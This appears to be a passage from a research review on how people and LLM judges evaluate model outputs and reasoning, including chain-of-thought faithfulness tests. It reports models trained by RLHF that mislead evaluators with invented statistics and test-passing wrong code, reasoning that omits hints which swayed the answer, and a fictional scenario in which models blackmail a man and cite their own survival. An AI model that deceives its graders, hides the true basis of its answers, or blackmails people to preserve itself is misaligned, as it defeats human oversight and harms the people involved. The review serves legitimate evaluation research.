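A well-known hoax from 2014 tested machines rather than human readers. Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, worked with students on a program that turns up to three keywords into a grammatical but meaningless essay full of rare words. A commercial grading program gave one of these essays, on privacy, 5.4 points out of 6. The grader rewarded features that usually accompany good writing, much as LLM judges did with empty openers. A person would probably have noticed the nonsense within a sentence or two, so the hoax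 is weak evidence about human readers.

### Training a model on human approval

People can't grade every output a model produces in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they grade or compare a sample, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and its predictions serve as the reward. Anything that sways the graders' verdicts can therefore affect the reward.

Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes wrong answers harder for people to spot. In a reading task, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question, chose one of two possible answers, and argued for it. In a programming task, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The researchers took the correct reading answers from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, and checked each program with an average of 34 automatic tests.

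The 35 evaluators for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The ten evaluators for the programming task were engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. Nobody told the evaluators whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

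| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | Mistaken verdicts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% |
| Reading, human grades of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

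The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the second row, the evaluators did worse than chance, even though they had the passage in front of them. They hadn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. On the reading task, they also accepted more wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF.

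The trained reading model invented convincing statistics, picked out passages that seemed to support its answer, and kept its arguments consistent. The original model had sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. Part of the rise in accepted errors may therefore come from the loss of obvious blunders rather than from skill at misleading people. The effect on readers is much the same, because they no longer have those blunders to warn them.

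In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. Their code was also more tangled, which led people to rely on tests instead of following the logic. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but was accepted by its evaluator, while an earlier program that passed 58.3% failed the evaluator's first test.

The programming result is less surprising than it looks, because a model trained this way is likely to pass the kind of tests people write. Wen and colleagues observed that people checking programs wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests, then rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the benchmark. The first row of the table is stronger evidence because the reward there came from ordinary users' preferences between chatbot answers. When the researchers rewarded correctness itself, the models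 got more answers right and misled people far less often when they were wrong, so the imperfect reward was probably to blame.

The three-minute time limit also matters. A 5,000-token passage is roughly 3,700 words and takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Evaluators therefore had to choose which parts to read, and following the model's argument was an obvious way to choose. The models were also small, with about 7 billion parameters, and are now old. Current models can write more persuasively but make fewer mistakes, so the false positive rates might not apply to them.

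### A jury and an LLM judge mark the same exam

Experts with more time did much better in a Polish study. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the entrance exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, a candidate decides a case and drafts the judgment. The exam's official jury marked the models' judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using the official criteria and the correct legal analysis.

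| Model | Jury's total (of 100) | GPT-4o's total (of 100) | Jury on use of the law (of 30) | GPT-4o on use of the law (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark is 50, so GPT-4o would have passed all three models and the jury would have passed none. Their scores for language, which was worth 10 points, differed much less. The jury gave 7, 7 and 3, and GPT-4o gave 8 each time. Nearly all of the gap between their total scores came from the substance. The jury found citations of provisions that don't exist and precedents that had little to do with the case, and it concluded that GPT-4.1 had "invented a problem not present in the case". GPT-4o overlooked most of these errors, even though it had the right answers to compare with the judgments.

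At first glance, the jurors too thought the polished judgments looked legally sound, and they changed their minds only on a closer reading. Their expertise enabled them to find the errors, but they still had to check the reasoning against the law.

The test was small, covering only three judgments on one case, and the judge model is now old. The jurors also knew that AI had written the texts, because the law prevented the researchers from mixing them with human candidates' work. The jurors said this knowledge made no difference because the judgments were so much worse than the human ones, but people often misjudge their own biases. The published criticisms also contradict each other. The jury is reported to have faulted Claude for naming a panel of one instead of three, and GPT-4.1 for naming several members when the same case required one, so either the jury or the paper made a mistake.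 The invented provisions are firmer evidence, since anyone can look up whether an article of a statute exists.

### When the experts disagree

Readers can't check a research proposal against an authoritative text, as they can check a legal argument against a statute. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. They asked ten researchers in the field, with between six months and four years of experience, to score the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

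Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Afterwards, researchers from different discussion pairs agreed 49% of the time. When the first researcher was strongly confident, agreement was 59% before discussion and 68% after, but the samples were small enough that this increase could be chance. Discussion did not bring the field to a consensus, though at most it may have helped people recognise which of their opinions deserved confidence.

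Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from the 92 clearest pairs of proposals, those in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between 40% and 60%, so Fable 5's result is only marginally better than chance.

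Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, but only about 25% on the 18 pairs in which they answered the same question. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal addressed its question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Apparent relevance seems to have misled the models much as apparent effort misleads people.

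Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing, although Baig and colleagues place both among the leading models on general tests of agents.

### Agreement is not accuracy

A low score on TASTE shows that a model is bad at predicting what experts prefer. It may still be good at judging research, because the labels record the experts' opinions rather than how the proposals turned out.

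A simple calculation shows how far the two can differ. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, each expert picks it with probability *p*, and the experts' mistakes are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% then means that each expert is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore match one expert's labels on only 87% of the pairs, and a model that matched 60% of the labels would be right on about 64% of the pairs. With the original agreement of 53%, each expert would be right only 62% of the time.

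The assumption that the researchers' judgments are independent is doubtful. Baig and colleagues recruited all ten from two organisations and acknowledge that the researchers' views may not be typical. If they have all read the same papers and share a mistaken belief about a technique, they will agree on the wrong answer, and a model that correctly identifies the flaw will lose points.

One way round this is to compare judgments with what happened later. Baig and colleagues cite studies that compared them with experimental results, citation counts, or whether and where a paper was published. Citations and publication still depend on other researchers' opinions, but an experiment can show that the experts were wrong.

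Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, are more cautious about what counts as an error. They compare the directions models would pursue next with those proposed by a study's human authors, but don't treat the authors' choices as correct. Some models consistently prefer other directions, and different models share some of these preferences. The shared preferences could reflect insight or bias, and agreement alone, whether among models or experts, can't show which.

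### What expertise, time and sources can fix

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and used a language model to sort the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in another 9% one of them did not know about relevant earlier work. More time and a literature search could plausibly resolve most of these cases, which make up about a third of the total.

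Extra reading time would do little to resolve two other kinds of disagreement. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings, and only an experiment could show who was right. In 21%, they gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty, and these disagreements may have no correct answer.

The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal, plus about four minutes to discuss each one. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The misreadings suggest that this objection is reasonable, at least for the people.

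Time helps most when the reader can use it to check something. Wen and colleagues relied on untimed readers for the correct answers to their reading questions, so people could answer them given enough time with the passage. But those readers had not seen a persuasive argument for the wrong answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much extra time would have helped the evaluators who had. The evaluators also had the passage, but some of the misleading arguments quoted real parts of it, so checking only the quotes may not reveal the error. It is probably safer to look for the answer in the source before reading the model's argument.

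In the refund example, a shop manager can check the approval against the order record and the parcel in a minute or two, but spending longer on those checks would not reveal that the model approves every premium member. To notice that, the manager would have to compare the model's decisions across many customers, or use its stated reasons to predict new decisions and then test those predictions.

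## Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

A model's solution to a competition problem can run to hundreds of steps. To understand why it succeeded or failed, a reader has to work out which steps decided the answer, and the obvious method is to look for steps that sound decisive. Du and colleagues measured which steps changed the outcome, then tested whether LLM judges could identify them.

### Two checks that look alike

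One example is a long solution to a geometry problem. At step 220, the model writes that the problem setup may contain an error and that it will check the setup again. At step 305, it writes that the coordinates of point A may be wrong. Both steps read like routine self-checks.

The researchers measured each step's causal importance, which they call its advantage, by resampling from just before and just after the step. The first check changed nothing, but the second found a sign error. This check raised the probability of the model's correct final answer from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

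The example is a little easier for readers to judge than it seems. The first check mentions nothing specific, but the second mentions a particular point, and a reader who worked out the coordinates would find that the model had put it in the wrong place.

### How to measure a step's influence

Du and colleagues took 30 problems from each of six mathematics tests, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to AIME. Three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote ten solutions to each problem, or 1,800 per model. The smallest also solved problems from three of the tests in "thinking" mode, which produces much longer reasoning text. The researchers sampled 50 continuations at every step and called a step consequential if there was at least a 95% probability that its advantage was above 0.1 or below −0.1.

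Fifty continuations per step are too few to establish this by comparing neighbouring steps. When the true probability is near 50%, the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.1, as large as the threshold. The researchers therefore assumed that the probability stays level for a while and then jumps, and pooled the continuations on each side of a possible jump. With 25 steps on each side, the standard error falls to 0.02. When they selected steps using half of the continuations, 97–99% of those steps also passed on the other half, compared with only 10–36% when they compared neighbouring steps one pair at a time. If the probability climbs gradually, the method may credit the whole climb to one step.

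Only about 2% of steps in the smallest model's ordinary solutions were consequential, and about 0.5% in thinking mode. Solutions to easy problems often had none, because the model was nearly certain of its answer from the start. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, similarly found that a single step often settles the answer and that later steps don't change its probability.

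A step can have a low advantage and still be necessary. Suppose the refund model counts the days correctly 95% of the time, and approves the refund in 95% of cases after a correct count but only 15% after a wrong one. Before the count, the probability of approval is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.15 = 0.91, so a correct count has an advantage of only 0.04. Compared with writing a wrong count, it raises the probability by 0.80. Du and colleagues prove that the two measures are related by

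advantage over the alternatives = advantage / (1 − probability of writing the step)

which here is 0.04 / 0.05 = 0.80. They did not use the second measure in their experiments because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps count as the same.

The choice of measure can change which steps look important. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) sampled 100 continuations at each sentence of 20 solutions from a 14-billion-parameter model. Calculations seemed to matter most when they interrupted the model and made it answer immediately, but plans and changes of direction mattered more when they let it continue and compared each sentence with alternatives that differed in meaning. A calculation may supply the answer even though an earlier plan made it almost inevitable. A reader who picks the calculation as the important step therefore isn't simply wrong, although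 Du and colleagues' measure might count that choice as a mistake.

### How well judges did

Du and colleagues used four Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters as judges. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the whole solution and the step to rate. The prompt included a definition of advantage and a warning that most steps have almost none. The judges could reason before answering.

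The researchers scored the judges by PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged steps that are consequential, and recall is the share of consequential steps that the judge flags. PR-AUC averages precision across all levels of recall, so random guessing scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential. Noise in the measurements would keep even a perfect judge from scoring 1. To estimate a realistic maximum, or noise ceiling, the researchers used half of the continuations to predict labels derived from the other half, which scored about 0.6.

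The smallest judge scored 0.021, hardly better than guessing, and the best, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, scored 0.065. The researchers also asked judges for the probability of the final answer at successive steps and subtracted each estimate from the next, but this method was no better than guessing for judges of any size.

They then fine-tuned the same four models on measured steps, which helped a great deal with solutions that ended in a wrong answer (0.28–0.30) but much less with correct ones (0.065–0.10). The difference is easiest to see in the 0.5% of steps that these fine-tuned critics rated most important:

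| Solutions | Critics' picks that were consequential | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, same tests as in training | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Wrong answer, a new test | 55–72% | 61–62% |
| Correct answer, same tests as in training | 8–16% | 72% |
| Correct answer, a new test | 18–29% | 56% |

In wrong solutions, the critics' top picks were about as good as the measurement noise allowed. In correct solutions, most of their picks had made no measurable difference. The same pattern held for the 8-billion-parameter model's solutions. In thinking mode, the scores were lower, but so was the highest score the noise allowed.

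### Why wrong solutions are easier

Du and colleagues suggest two reasons. Without thinking mode, the steps that most often mattered in wrong solutions were those that stated the final answer, apparently because the model tended to make up an answer at the end instead of working towards one. A critic can find such a step without understanding the mathematics. Obvious mistakes may also be easier to recognise than the idea that made a solution work.

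Another of their tests favours the first reason. They repeated the analysis using the probability of the correct answer instead of the model's own final answer. The two probabilities are identical in a correct solution but can differ sharply in a wrong one. If a model has almost no chance of solving a problem and invents the answer 12, the probability of 12 jumps while the probability of the correct answer stays near zero. On this measure, the critics no longer did better on wrong solutions and, relative to guessing, did at least as well on correct ones.

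If the critics had mainly been spotting mistakes, they should have kept their advantage on wrong solutions, because a mistake that ruins a promising solution lowers the probability of the correct answer. They may instead have learned to recognise when the model commits to an answer, which is little help in finding what went wrong.

### People find it hard too

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, had 80 people with university degrees read reasoning text about grade-school maths problems. For each of 50 target sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if removed. They were right 29% of the time, when guessing would have scored 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. Spending longer on a question did not help. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular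 answer was right only 40% of the time.

The test partly measured how well participants could guess what a model would write next. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of a sprint. The correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model started by considering what it should find first. A participant who chose the sentence that mentions 60 metres gave a sensible answer to a different question, about which earlier statement supports the target. The models solved every problem in the test, so changing one sentence needn't have affected the answer.

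The results also depended on the model. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's text but 21% on Qwen3-32B's, which is below chance. There were only about 25 questions per model, so the choice of questions may explain some of that gap.

### Is the information missing from the text?

Du and colleagues suggest that the text of a correct solution may contain little usable information about which steps mattered. If so, even a more skilled reader could not reliably identify those steps.

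The argument is sound when the reader doesn't know which model wrote the text. Suppose two refund models write the same approval. One always counts the days correctly, so its count has an advantage of zero. The other counts correctly 60% of the time and approves only after a correct count, so the same count has an advantage of 0.4. A reader who sees only the text can't give both counts the right score.

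Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *State over Tokens* that the text doesn't determine what process produced it. They compare a model to a person whose memory resets every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The board has to hold whatever the person needs to continue, but it doesn't have to record the thinking done in each interval, and the person could write in a private code.

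Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A program can get the 42 by multiplying pairs of earlier terms and adding the products:

1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1 = 42

A program could also calculate the last Catalan number from only the previous term, 14 × 18 / 6 = 42, and the written sequence would be the same. It could even write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and subtract ten whenever it reads a number back. A private code like this would be a bigger obstacle for a reader than a missing intermediate step. These examples show that such methods are possible, but they give no reason to think that language models commonly use them.

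The critics in Du and colleagues' study had an easier task than the reader of the two refund approvals, because every solution they judged in a given test came from one known model, and they had trained on measurements of that model's steps. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* that a model's internal state is a deterministic function of the text so far. Its probabilities for what comes next are too, so for a fixed model and sampling method, the text determines each step's advantage exactly. Anyone who can work out how that model would continue can get this information. Resampling works it out by running the model.

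A better reader could therefore do better in principle, but the evidence on whether one would in practice is mixed. The fine-tuned critics hardly improved between 1.7 and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that a more capable reader gains little from the same training examples. But the prompted judges' score tripled over the same range, and the largest judge was far smaller than today's leading models. Critics trained on the probability of the correct answer also improved with size, from 0.028 to 0.092.

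A frontier model that could solve the geometry problem could probably identify which check had found the error. Estimating the advantage would also require the probability that the weaker model would have found the error later anyway. That probability depends on how the weaker model usually behaves, which skill at geometry doesn't reveal. I expect better judges to close some of the gap but not all of it.

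Measurement errors may also explain poor scores. Subhnil and colleagues looked for the step at which a failing solution became unrecoverable, meaning that at most 10% of continuations from that point or any later one reached the correct answer. Even classifiers that read the model's internal activity did not individually beat a rule that guessed a late step from the solution's length. The researchers suspect that their labels, based on 4 to 16 continuations at each point, were too noisy. Du and colleagues' labels are much more reliable, and the critics' scores can be compared with their noise ceiling, the best score those labels would allow, to see how far the critics fell short.

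Resampling doesn't require a good reader, but it takes a lot of computation. At 50 continuations per step, a solution with 300 steps needs about 15,000. The evaluator must also be able to restart the model partway through its reasoning, which generally requires a model with open weights.

### Beyond small models and mathematics

Du and colleagues compared judged with measured importance only for small models and mathematics. In a separate test, they used resampling on moral questions, asking the 1.7-billion-parameter model, in thinking mode, whether the author of an online post had behaved badly. At least one step was consequential in 58% of its responses, but this fell to 15% when the prompt added that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong. In one response to the prompt with the expert's opinion, the text went back and forth about the author's behaviour while the probability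 of the final answer stayed close to 100%.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied resampling to four models with 32 to 671 billion parameters. In a fictional scenario, the models could blackmail a man by threatening to reveal his affair. Their reasoning text sometimes included sentences that appear to state a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations".

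For each model, the researchers took 20 reasoning texts that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations at each sentence. A model that leaves out an idea at one point often states it later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the whole text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and the model's decisions hardly changed without them. Sentences that planned the threat had more effect. A simpler measure, which allowed ideas to return, had shown little difference between the kinds of sentence.

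Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation probably doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail. Their experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that *writing about* self-preservation doesn't drive it. A model could have this motive and act on it without writing it down, just as the refund model could favour premium members without mentioning them. Removing a true sentence about the motive would then leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

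The researchers also studied how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview a job applicant. Sentences calling the applicant overqualified pushed it towards no, but so did sentences noting that the applicant spoke both English and Spanish, which a reader would probably count in the applicant's favour. The two experiments show that a sentence's apparent role can be misleading in larger models and in other kinds of decision. They don't show how often readers would be wrong outside mathematics, because no readers were asked to guess which sentences mattered.

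### Errors are easier to find than influence

A reader can usually tell whether a step is wrong from the problem and the steps before it, without knowing anything about the model. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) replaced one step in each of 450 correct maths solutions with a plausible but illogical version. Three LLM judges, all now old, recognised 83–95% of the altered steps when asked about them directly, but they also rejected 10–30% of the original, correct steps. Given the whole solution, they located the altered step 56–68% of the time, but they reported an error in 40–55% of the solutions that had none.

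The judges were far from perfect, but they were clearly getting useful information from the text. Their task also differs from finding the steps that mattered. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) notes that a model can correct a flawed step later and still reach the right answer, so an error may have little influence. Correct steps can also matter a great deal, as the check that found the misplaced point did. In a long solution that revises earlier work, the first error may not be the step that made failure likely.

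Developers training process reward models can mistake a repaired error for a correct step. A common method labels a step correct if some continuations from it reach the right answer, even if they do so by repairing an error in that step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) corrects for this by having a language model look for later repairs and mark the original step as wrong.

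*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared graders trained on different kinds of label. Human labels worked best for locating errors, followed by labels from an LLM judge and then labels from resampling. For choosing the best of eight solutions, resampling labels worked best and human labels worst. A careful reader can tell a developer whether a step is true, but the developer needs to run the model to find out how that step changed the model's chances of reaching the right answer.

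## Does the answer change when the reasoning is altered?

An evaluator who can run the model can test which steps mattered instead of guessing from the text. Du and colleagues did this by having the model write many continuations. Editing the reasoning or the question and checking whether the answer changes takes less computation. If the refund model approves the return whatever day count is in its reasoning, the approval probably did not depend on the count.

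### How the tests work

Two research groups introduced most of these tests in 2023, as Young describes in *Lie to Me* (2026). Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to questions, such as an answer attributed to an expert. The cues swayed models whose reasoning text never mentioned them. Tamera Lanham and colleagues edited the reasoning text of Claude models by cutting it short, inserting mistakes and rephrasing it. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

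Applied to the refund approval, the tests look like this:

| Test | What the evaluator does | Expected result if the text is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts the text off before the day count and makes the model decide at once | The decision changes |
| Filler | Replaces the whole text with dots | The decision changes |
| Deletion | Removes "17 days, within the 30 allowed" | The decision changes |
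| Added mistake | Changes "17 days" to "47 days" and lets the model continue | The decision changes |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the opening and lets the model continue | The decision stays the same |
| Hint | Adds a note that the manager would refuse the refund | If the decision changes, the text mentions the note |

A changed answer is a crude measure, because an edit can make a model much less certain without changing its choice. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, therefore use the original answer's probability before the edit, *z*, and after it, *z*′:

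score = *z* − *z*′

If cutting off the text lowers the probability of approval from 0.95 to 0.30, the score is 0.65.

### Influences that go unmentioned

In a hint test, the evaluator first has to establish that the hint had an effect. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers record the model's answer to a multiple-choice question and pick one of the other options at random. They ask again, adding that a Stanford professor thinks this option is right. If the model switches to it, they check whether the reasoning text mentions the professor.

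Young ran hint tests on twelve open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share of texts that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. An earlier study had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied with the kind of hint, and was only 35.5% for one kind.

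A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress mention of it, though final answers are also shorter and leave out much else. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

These percentages depend on what the evaluator counts as an acknowledgement. Three automatic classifiers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same cases. On hints that appeal to a user's opinion, some of them agreed barely more than chance would predict (kappa = 0.06).

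The model may also have changed its answer for reasons other than the hint. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, took problems that Llama-3.1-8B had got wrong and hinted at the right answer. When the model switched to that answer without mentioning the hint, they counted the hint as an unacknowledged influence. But on a fresh attempt with no hint, the model solved 59% of those problems, so many of the switches might have happened anyway. Young set the models to pick the most probable token each time, which removes most of this randomness. Even then, a harmless extra sentence can alter an answer, so a hint test also needs a control with an irrelevant note.

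*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* raises a different objection, that reasoning text can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, the manager's note might lead the refund model to give the scuffed box more weight and then refuse the refund because of it. The text would correctly give the immediate reason but omit why the model gave the box so much weight. That may be enough for someone who wants to know which facts the decision rests on, but an auditor looking for improper pressure would miss the note's influence.

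Evaluators can also change facts that should matter. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) altered the clinical evidence in medical questions and had models reason again. After about 73% of the edits, the reasoning text did not mention the change and the diagnosis stayed the same. An unchanged diagnosis can be right when the remaining evidence still supports it, but one would expect careful reasoning to at least mention the new finding.

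### When two steps do the same job

Deleting one step at a time can miss steps that matter. Suppose the refund model writes "Delivered 3 March, requested 20 March: 17 days" and then "Check: 3 plus 17 is 20, so 17 days is right." If the evaluator deletes either sentence, the model can still get the 17 from the other. Neither deletion changes the decision, so neither sentence appears to matter, even if the model would misjudge the deadline with both deleted.

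The evaluator therefore needs to test two properties. A step is necessary if the answer changes when the step alone is altered. It is sufficient if it can still lead the model to the answer when the other steps no longer support it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, combine the two in a True-Thinking Score. They alter steps by making small random changes to the numbers, then add "The final result is" so that the model answers immediately. If *P* is the probability that the model gives its original final answer, then

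necessity = *P*(earlier steps intact, step intact) − *P*(earlier steps intact, step altered)

sufficiency = *P*(earlier steps altered, step intact) − *P*(earlier steps altered, step altered)

score = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

For the check in the refund text, when the first count is intact, the probability of approval might be 0.95 with the correct check and 0.93 with an altered one, so the necessity is only 0.02. When the first count is changed to 47 days, the probability might be 0.85 with the correct check and 0.10 with an altered one, so the sufficiency is 0.75. The score is 0.385, and the check works as a backup for the first count.

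### How many steps are decorative?

Zhao, Sun and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps Qwen3.6-35B wrote were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps. On the harder AIME problems, only 6.4% of a small model's steps scored above 0.3.

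Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers altered the numbers that came before a correct self-check. The model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer based on the altered numbers. In another example, the model followed the check and recovered the right answer. An evaluator who counted self-checks as signs of careful reasoning would have credited the model in both cases.

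The score is probably too low for early steps, because the model has to answer immediately after the step being tested. Suppose a solution sets up an equation in step 1 and solves it in step 20. A model that has to answer after step 1 will probably be wrong whether the equation is intact or altered. The equation then scores near zero, even though the rest of the solution depends on it. This could help explain why later steps scored higher on average.

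The researchers also deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from finished solutions, and accuracy stayed about the same. This is weak evidence that the steps were useless, since later steps may have contained their results. A training experiment gives better evidence that the model didn't need everything it wrote. After fine-tuning on 300 shortened solutions, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used an average of 488 tokens on MATH problems instead of 732, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of about a third.

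### Differences between models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including several whose weights are not public. They call an answer rigid if it stays the same however the reasoning is changed. They removed one sentence at a time to test necessity, then showed the model each sentence alone to test sufficiency. This costs one or two dollars per model and task. The table gives the share of sentences that passed each test on two tasks: deciding whether a review is positive or negative, and grade-school arithmetic.

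| Model | Reviews, necessary | Reviews, sufficient | Arithmetic, necessary | Arithmetic, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 16.5% | 79.5% | 1.4% | 90.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1% | 60.7% | 28.4% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 92.5% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

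Basu and Chakraborty's overall score is necessity × (1 − sufficiency), which gives o4-mini 0.87 on reviews and GPT-5.4 almost zero. Sufficiency lowers a step's score because a single sentence that gives away the answer suggests that the model did not need the chain. Zhao, Sun and colleagues count sufficiency in a step's favour, so the check in the refund text would score well on their measure and almost zero on Basu and Chakraborty's.

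The figures for o4-mini look suspicious. It recovered its original answer 1.6% of the time, but a review has only two possible ratings, so a model that guessed would do so about half the time. This suggests that something other than reasoning was involved, perhaps blank or malformed replies that the program counted as changed answers.

The same doubt applies to a category that Basu and Chakraborty call scaffolding, in which writing steps helps but no particular step matters. Their main example is Kimi-K2.5, which got 2% of the arithmetic problems right when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out steps. They conclude that the model cannot work without steps. But it also got only 0–3% of the reviews right when answering directly, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Three different prompts did not fix this, so the model was probably failing at the more basic task of producing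 a usable answer.

Basu and Chakraborty attribute the differences to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They acknowledge that xAI has not said how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode and that they classified the mode by its behaviour, so Grok-4 is poor evidence for this explanation.

The low scores are easier to believe, but they may reflect the model's competence. One review in the test contains the words "very, very slow". A capable model doesn't need five sentences of reasoning to see that this is negative, so deleting one sentence shouldn't change its answer. We can learn little from such results about harder tasks, where the model may have to do some of its reasoning in the text.

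In a small experiment relevant to imitation, Basu and Chakraborty told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The model wrote more about why its steps mattered, averaging 17.6 steps instead of 12.3, but the share of steps that were necessary rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

### Better answers without better reasoning

Writing out reasoning steps may improve a model's answers even when the steps don't make sense. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) tested this with small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes.

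The training texts recorded how a standard algorithm, A* (pronounced "A star"), solved each maze. A* keeps a list of squares to explore and repeatedly takes the one with the lowest value of

*f* = *g* + *h*

where *g* is the distance from the start and *h* is an estimate of the distance still to go. Each record listed the squares that the algorithm added to the list or finished with, followed by the path it found. Unlike ordinary reasoning text, a record of this kind has an exact meaning. A program can replay it and mark it invalid if even one move breaks the rules, for example by entering a wall.

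The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths, but paired each maze with the record of a search through a different maze.

| Training text | Correct paths | Valid records among correct paths |
|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | None written |
| Path and matching record | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Path and swapped record | 83.3% | 0% |

These results are for mazes made of narrow corridors. On more open mazes, models trained on swapped records found 89.1% of the paths, compared with 56.2% for models trained on matching records.

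Valmeekam and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for correct paths. The accuracy of the model trained on matching records of open mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct answers that had valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The corridor model's accuracy also rose, from 79.9% to 89.6%, while its records stayed about 97–98% valid. Rewarding correct answers can therefore make the written steps less valid, but doesn't always.

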